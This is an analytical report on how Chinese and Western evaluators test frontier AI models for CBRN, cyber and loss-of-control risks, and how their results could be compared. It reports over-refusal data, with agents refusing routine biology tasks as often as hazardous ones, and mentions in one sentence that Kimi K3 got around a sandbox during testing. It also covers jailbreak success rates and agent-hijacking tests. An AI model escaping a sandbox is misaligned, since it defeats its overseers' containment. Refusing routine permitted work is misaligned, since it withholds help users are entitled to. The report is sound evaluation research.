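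OpenAI is more open about the difficulty of studying nuclear risk. It builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and its CBRN tiers describe only those. It says it treats nuclear weapons differently because anyone trying to build one would face large physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material, and because much of the necessary knowledge is secret. It writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and plans to keep working on the subject with national security officials.

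In China, TC260 names nuclear weapons, but its framework includes no test. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI test only biology and chemistry. ForesightSafety Bench includes CBRN in its dimension on help with mass harm, and is the only test suite in the table, Chinese or Western, whose stated scope includes nuclear and radiological questions. Its developers give no separate score for these questions, so a reader can't tell whether a model's poor result comes from nuclear questions or biological ones.

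None of this justifies treating nuclear risk as solved or as equal to biological risk. OpenAI's point about physical obstacles is a good reason to test for biological risks first, but a weaker reason to neglect radiological risk, because a device that spreads radioactive material doesn't need fissile material or a working nuclear explosive.

### How deeply does each side test biology?

Biology is the best hazard for comparing depth, because evaluators in both China and the West have published several kinds of test.

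**Knowledge questions** are the easiest tests to run. Shanghai AI Laboratory and many Western evaluators have used them. A high score shows that a model knows facts relevant to a weapon, but many of those facts are in textbooks. The Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, covers the practical know-how that laboratory workers pick up from experience. This tacit knowledge is harder to look up. A low score on such a test is reassuring if the evaluator has made sure that the model was not refusing to answer.

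**Comparisons with experts** help readers interpret those scores, and the Chinese and Western findings agree. Concordia AI found in 2025 that several models beat experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. SecureBio, whose dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies, reports that frontier models have exceeded its human-expert baselines. The dashboard also includes newer tests in which a model works as an agent.

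This result is alarming, but it makes the comparison with experts less useful for deciding which models to release, because once most leading models beat the experts, the test can't be used to tell more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

Western work is clearly ahead on refusal tests. Concordia AI and the ForesightSafety Bench team mainly measure how often a model gives or declines to give a harmful answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that also checks whether a model still answers safe questions, to detect blanket refusal.

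*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that do research tasks. Its benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that conceal a biosecurity hazard. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that gives it tools. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones.

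This finding is serious for anyone who relies on refusal rates, because an agent can refuse many hazardous tasks without recognizing that they are hazardous. If it refuses 60% of the hazardous tasks and 60% of the routine ones, it can't tell them apart. A Chinese test that included only the hazardous tasks would miss this.

Western evaluators also put more work into measuring resistance to attack. Gray Swan has tested safeguards against biological misuse on 54 models and keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026, a single attack attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 44% for Astra (1 − 0.971²⁰) and 72% for Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, but even these low rates give little protection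 against an attacker who keeps trying.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to get past a model's safeguards reliably. It covers four leading models and includes chemical and cyber misuse. Cost is easier for a policymaker to interpret than a percentage, because it suggests which attackers the safeguards would stop. For an open-weight model, the relevant figure would be the cost of retraining it.

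Western evaluators haven't agreed on a standard either. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models.

**Trials with human participants**, in which some beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help and others without it, would provide the strongest evidence. None of the nine Chinese and Western companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index had run such a trial on its flagship model.

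Most of the tests measure what a model can do by itself, so they fit poorly with OpenAI's and Google's thresholds, which concern what people can do with a model's help. A model reaches OpenAI's second CBRN tier when it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google's threshold is based on how much a model helps people with low to medium resources, compared with having no generative AI.

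The companies use judgment when tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI writes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that reaching the target score doesn't prove a model has it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Shanghai AI Laboratory was similarly unsure about biological and chemical risks in 2025, and it left the models' risk zone undecided. OpenAI's rule is better for making decisions because a developer knows what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

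### Why do the lists differ?

#### Regulators' priorities

Much of the pattern follows what regulators ask for. CAICT has described Chinese benchmarks as more focused on compliance than foreign ones, and the ministry's second benchmark is meant to help companies comply with rules.

Regulation has also influenced the Western lists. In 2025, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. A year later, the framework it wrote to meet the EU code included harmful manipulation as one of four categories, in wording close to the EU's own, but the category still had no tiers. OpenAI seems to have added the hazard because a regulator had named it, before working out how to test it.

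But companies don't always test for a hazard just because it is on an official list. The Future of Life Institute gave the French company Mistral an F for risk assessment in July 2026, the same grade as DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu, although the EU had published its code a year earlier. Chinese authorities also want more than content tests. Two Beijing city bodies helped fund ForesightSafety Bench, and TC260 names almost every severe hazard in the table. Regulators' priorities are a better explanation of what companies have to test than of what Chinese researchers choose to study.

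#### Access to classified expertise

Secrecy probably explains why the radiological and nuclear row is nearly empty for both Chinese and Western schemes, because it leaves few independent evaluators able to write or mark realistic questions. OpenAI's statement about nuclear weapons is direct evidence that secrecy limits testing.

Secrecy explains much less about the difference between China and the West. The ministry's benchmark has no headings for nuclear risks, biological risks or loss of control. A lack of weapons specialists would not explain the omission of loss of control, which evaluators can test without secret knowledge. It is also a weaker explanation for the omission of biological risks, because Concordia AI has been able to assess them with public tests that have expert baselines.

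Shanghai AI Laboratory says it needs more threat modelling in biology and chemistry. That could reflect limited access to specialists, but it could equally reflect a lack of time or money. There is little public evidence about which Chinese evaluators can consult weapons experts in government.

#### Different views of catastrophic risk

CAICT's method gives lower priority to dangers that are unlikely or technically immature, so loss of control ranked fairly low in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, argues that an unlikely danger can belong in a frontier framework if the potential harm is catastrophic and there is a credible path to it.

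For example, a hazard with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people has the same expected death toll as one that is certain to kill 1,000 people a year. CAICT's method favours dealing with the certain harm first, especially if the technology behind the rare catastrophe is immature. The Forum's criteria favour the rare catastrophe and might exclude the certain harm. Both choices are defensible, and they produce different lists of hazards even when people agree on the probabilities and death tolls.

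Chinese organizations differ among themselves on this, so the positions do not divide into Chinese and Western views. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI reason much more like the Forum than like CAICT, and the laboratory's red lines come partly from meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. CAICT's list has also included deception and loss of control since February 2026.

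## Can a Chinese result be compared with a Western one?

Readers can already compare some Chinese and Western results, mainly on cyber capability, where evaluators in both places run the same public benchmarks on models that anyone can download. Comparing results on biological risk or loss of control is much harder, and nobody can yet compare which models each side considers too dangerous to release.

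### Five things that have to match

A full comparison between two results has five conditions:

1. Both evaluators define the hazard in the same way. "Cyber risk" could mean that a model writes faulty code or that it can break into a network.
2. They use the same test items, or at least items whose relative difficulty they know.
3. They test under the same conditions, which means the same version of the model, language, tools, elicitation and judge (the person or model that marks the answers).
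4. They apply the same threshold, so that the same score leads to the same decision.
5. Both sides trust whoever ran the test.

Not every reader needs all five. A regulator needs a threshold to act on a foreign result, but a researcher can rank two models on one skill without one. Trust matters less when the other side can repeat the test, as it can with a public benchmark and an open-weight model.

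The table rates the Chinese initiatives against Western government and company evaluations in general. The ratings are judgments, and "partly" covers a wide range. A dash means the initiative has no tests or has published none.

| Initiative | Hazard definition | Test items | Test conditions | Threshold | Trusted evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA company commitments | No | – | – | No | No |
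| CAICT's benchmark | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| The ministry's second benchmark | No | – | – | No | No |
| TC260's framework | Mostly | – | – | No | – |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Concordia AI | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly |
| ForesightSafety Bench | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

Concordia AI's results come closest to being comparable with Western ones because it relies on well-known public benchmarks, many of which Western evaluators also use. Shanghai AI Laboratory gets the only partial mark for thresholds because its red and yellow lines are similar in form to those of Western companies, but it hasn't published the cut-offs. CAICT gets low marks largely because of what it leaves unpublished, and it could quickly improve several of them by naming the models it tests and publishing its scoring rules.

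### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu released on 16 June 2026, is the best test case for these conditions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability, cyber capability, agent security and safeguards. CAISI set no thresholds in these areas, so it ranked the model without judging whether Zhipu should have released it.

CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers with the settings that Zhipu recommends. It used a compressed version of the parameters because Zhipu seems to serve the same version to its customers. It then reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check that nothing had gone wrong. It reached the American models through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions without system-level safeguards (the filters that a developer puts around a model) so that refusals would hide less of the models'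 ability.

The table gives some of the scores in per cent. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploiting known flaws in a browser component | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Security puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
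| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School contest mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the benchmark. There is almost no gap in school mathematics, because every model scores near the maximum. GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 points on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Leaked questions may explain part of the difference between these two leads, although the tests also measure different skills. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but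 CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private test.

Small choices in the set-up also affected scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Zhipu that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, so an evaluator who didn't have the prompt would have reported weaker performance.

### One scale from many tests

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

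p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales them so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. If one model has a 50% chance on a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 200 points ahead has a 76% chance (about 3.2 to 1), and one 400 points ahead has a 91% chance (10 to 1).

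CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and a separate one for cyber tasks. On the overall scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

This method is promising for international comparison because the models don't all have to take the same tests. For example, CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive from only some of the puzzles. But CAISI's simple version of the method gives each task a single difficulty for all models. It can't account for a task written in Chinese, which may be easy for a model trained mostly on Chinese text and hard for another model of equal general ability. Anyone who extended the scale across languages would have to find and drop such tasks.

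### Bare models and guarded services

CAISI's safeguard results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve offensive work but aren't worded in an openly malicious way. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. When it was used as an agent, none of 31 public hijacking attacks took control of it.

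In these tests, the American models had their filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would for someone who had downloaded it. This is a fair comparison for a downloaded model, but it doesn't describe Zhipu's own service, where the company can add filters. CAISI also didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed.

### What Chinese results can stand beside these?

The closest match is between results from Zhipu and CAISI, a US government body, on the public test ExploitBench. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, it reported a score of 54.4%, more than double its previous model's. If the previous model was GLM-5.2, Zhipu's figure for it was below 27.2%, which is consistent with CAISI's 21.4%. However, Zhipu had some reason to let the old model score low, since that made the new one look better.

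The gap between GLM-5.3's 54.4% and the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview is too small to support a ranking. CAISI ran a rebuilt version of the benchmark, and its figures also vary. In a joint test with Britain, published two weeks after the date on CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, which differs from the report's figure by 2.6 points. The standard error of the earlier figure was 0.9 points. If the later one was about as precise, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points, so the 2.6-point gap could be due to chance or a small change in the set-up. Neither could plausibly explain the jump from the low twenties to 54.4%. It is therefore much safer to conclude that GLM-5.3 is far more capable at this task than its predecessor than to claim that it equals Mythos Preview.

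CAICT's mostly anonymous results, which ChinAI summarises, are much less useful here. The four GLM models CAICT graded in July 2025 were about a year older than GLM-5.2. Its headline figure, that non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, can't be compared with CAISI's 21.4%. CAICT measured how often requests to 15 models succeeded, with refusals included, whereas CAISI measured the share of milestones one model reached in attacking 41 difficult flaws.

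Scores may not be comparable even when two evaluations draw on the same set of questions. Every model in CAISI's table got at least 90% of the GPQA Diamond questions right. Most models in ForesightSafety Bench had "violation rates" of 74% to 79% on GPQA. The teams tested different models and perhaps different subsets of the questions, but those differences can't account for such a gap between capable models.

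### CAISI's other Chinese models

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July and updated on 12 August, reports the newest government test of a Chinese model. The two institutes tested Moonshot's model before the planned release of its parameters, and it scored 32% on ExploitBench. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

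The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker can already reach.

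Kimi K3's position on the overall cyber scale is less certain than other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench. It also gives little information about the model's propensities. Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at UK AISI in the same month as the update, which readers might not have expected if they knew only that it trailed its American rivals.

CAISI had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed up to then. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Chinese content test and an American one could therefore produce opposite results for the same model. Refusals of dangerous requests may vary less between languages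 than political censorship does, but evaluators have to test this.

Results are also hard to compare when evaluators define a defect differently. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI counted how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. CAISI treats this as a defect, but a Chinese content regulator could well mark down a model for contradicting the same narratives.

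### Bridges that already exist

Shared public benchmarks are the most useful basis for comparison. Concordia AI uses the CyBench security puzzles, and CAISI includes older CyBench results in its cyber scale. If Concordia AI published its results task by task, an outsider could estimate where the models it tests fall on a scale like CAISI's. CAISI runs its agents in Inspect, a public toolkit from UK AISI, so a Chinese laboratory could copy much of the set-up.

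A second way to compare results is through AILuminate, a Western safeguard test with a Chinese version. MLCommons, an industry consortium, produces the test. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a demonstration version in Simplified Chinese that covers 12 hazards. One is weapons of mass destruction, and most of the others are ordinary content harms such as hate, defamation and privacy violations. It does not test for loss of control. Each test is a single artificial prompt, and a model judges whether the response breaks the rules.

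The grades are relative. MLCommons combines the two best-performing small open-weight models into a reference system and compares every other system with it.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

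If the reference system gives violating responses 4% of the time, a model that gives them 3.5% of the time is rated Good. If better small models later bring the reference rate down to 2%, the same model will be rated Fair. Because grades depend on the reference rate, a Good in Chinese and a Good in English may correspond to different rates of violating responses. Of the 15 systems in the Chinese demonstration, three were rated Very Good, ten Good and two Fair.

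MLCommons anonymised all 15 because the benchmark is still under development. Tencent, xAI and Nvidia each had an eligible system that was left out because the company either prohibits benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. The withdrawn versions of xAI's and Tencent's models date from February 2025, so the grades are also old. AILuminate shows that a common set of hazards and grades can work in Chinese, but nobody can yet use it to compare a named Chinese model with a named American one.

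Governments have done less together. Only Britain and the United States ran the joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. China was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from UK AISI, which had been operating since 2023.

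Chinese and Western researchers meet to agree on what to study. Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote the most recent result, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026), with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba, Huawei and UK AISI, but nobody from CAISI is listed. The steering committee includes Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, so people who shape risk frameworks in both China and the US were involved.

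Several of its priorities would make results easier to compare. The contributors want studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and tests of open-weight models after deliberate retraining for harm. They also want evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The contributors estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, a range that includes CAISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

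All of them took part as individuals, however, and Casper and Mindermann call the text a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It gives Chinese and Western evaluators a common research agenda, but the fact that two CAICT staff contributed doesn't oblige CAICT to publish a model's name.

### Secrets, names and motives

States have good reasons to keep some test items private. Realistic questions about pathogens show which knowledge their writers consider most useful for building a weapon. CAISI does not release its biology questions, malicious cyber requests or hijacking tests. Sharing them with a rival's institute would risk leaks to weapon builders and to developers, who could train their models to pass. However, this secrecy means that Chinese readers have to take the American biology results on trust.

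Anonymous results cause a different problem, because outsiders can't link two tests through a model that took both. Anonymity isn't unique to China. MLCommons also withheld model names in its demonstration, and the American models behind the 76.2% average for ExploitBench are unnamed too. CAICT's anonymity is a bigger obstacle to comparison because CAICT is the main source of official Chinese results.

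Each government also has a stake in how its rival's models score. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Lutnick also called relying on foreign AI dangerous. A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published an evaluation that found the opposite.

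The GLM-5.2 assessment is fairly good evidence that CAISI's staff don't just produce the answer their minister wants. They called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and their ExploitBench figure is compatible with Zhipu's. Political pressure may have more influence on whether results are published. The former official in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stalled inside the government. Chinese authorities have the same power over CAICT's results, and outsiders can't tell how many tests either side has left unpublished.

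Results also go out of date quickly because the models change so fast. Zhipu replaced GLM-5.2 within about two months, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test on which K3 had scored 33%, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the newer model's training data. At that point, the joint assessment of K3 was still the latest official assessment of Moonshot's cyber capability, and it was badly out of date.

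Users also change the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. An original model's score may not apply to its derivatives, particularly if someone has trained them to stop refusing harmful requests.

Open weights nevertheless make comparison easier in one important way. Laboratories in Shanghai and Washington can download the same file, confirm with a digital fingerprint that their copies are identical, and test the model without asking permission. They can't do this with a closed American model. CAISI got versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off, but Anthropic and OpenAI seem very unlikely to give CAICT the same access. Both sides can therefore check claims about GLM-5.2, while Chinese evaluators have to accept most claims about the strongest American models or test only the public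 versions.

### Should the two sides share methods or questions?

If the two sides shared methods first, they would agree on how to run and report a test, but each would write its own questions. An agreement might require every evaluator to state the exact model version, the language, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and how it marked the answers. Evaluators would also report how human experts did on the same questions.

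A reporting rule doesn't require any state to reveal sensitive test items, and it doesn't leak or become too easy, as questions do. It would also make results more useful at home, even if the other side didn't adopt it. CAICT's figures, for example, would help Chinese banks and regulators more if they separated what a model is unable to do from what it refuses to do.

The main objection is that two evaluators can follow the same method and still get scores that mean different things, because one wrote harder questions. An evaluator that wanted its country's models to look safe could follow every rule and still choose easy questions. Outsiders couldn't tell, and the agreed method would make the result seem more credible than it was. Some methods are also sensitive, because a procedure that draws out everything a model knows about a dangerous subject would help an attacker too.

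Sharing models would deal with part of the first objection without sharing any questions. Suppose American and Chinese evaluators each run their private cyber test on the same three open-weight models. They score 20%, 40% and 60% on the American test and 30%, 53% and 72% on the Chinese one. For each model, the odds of success are about 1.7 times as high on the Chinese test, so that test is easier by a steady amount. A fourth model that scores 50% on it would then be likely to score about 37% on the American test. (This uses CAISI's formula and assumes that the tasks within each test are about equally hard.)

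If the three models ranked differently on the two tests, the evaluators would know that the tests measured different skills or that something in the set-up was wrong. They would spot an easy test at once, because the shared models would do unusually well on it. The check would still not reveal whether an evaluator had trained its own country's new model on the private questions.

There is little reason to delay comparing results on cyber capability and software, because good public test items already exist and both sides use some of them. For biology, methods and shared models are probably the most that either government would accept. The methods would have to cover reporting and scoring but leave out the more sensitive details of elicitation. For loss of control, the two sides first need to agree on a definition.

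### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The US–China dialogue on AI has not yet reached the stage of testing. The two sides held their first AI talks in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

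ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither passage mentions evaluations, benchmarks or thresholds.

The best-known later agreement exists only as a spoken account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. It concerns how armed forces use AI and would not commit anyone to test a model.

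Gilad Abiri (2026), in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argued that the US-China AI dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Pre-release testing would be an obvious part of that discussion, and the two governments would then have to decide whether to accept results from each other's evaluators.

The incident channel could raise the same practical questions sooner. If a British or Chinese evaluator sees a model break out of a sandbox, a warning to another government is of little use unless it identifies the exact version of the model, the tools it had and the instructions it was following. A shared testing method would have to record the same details.
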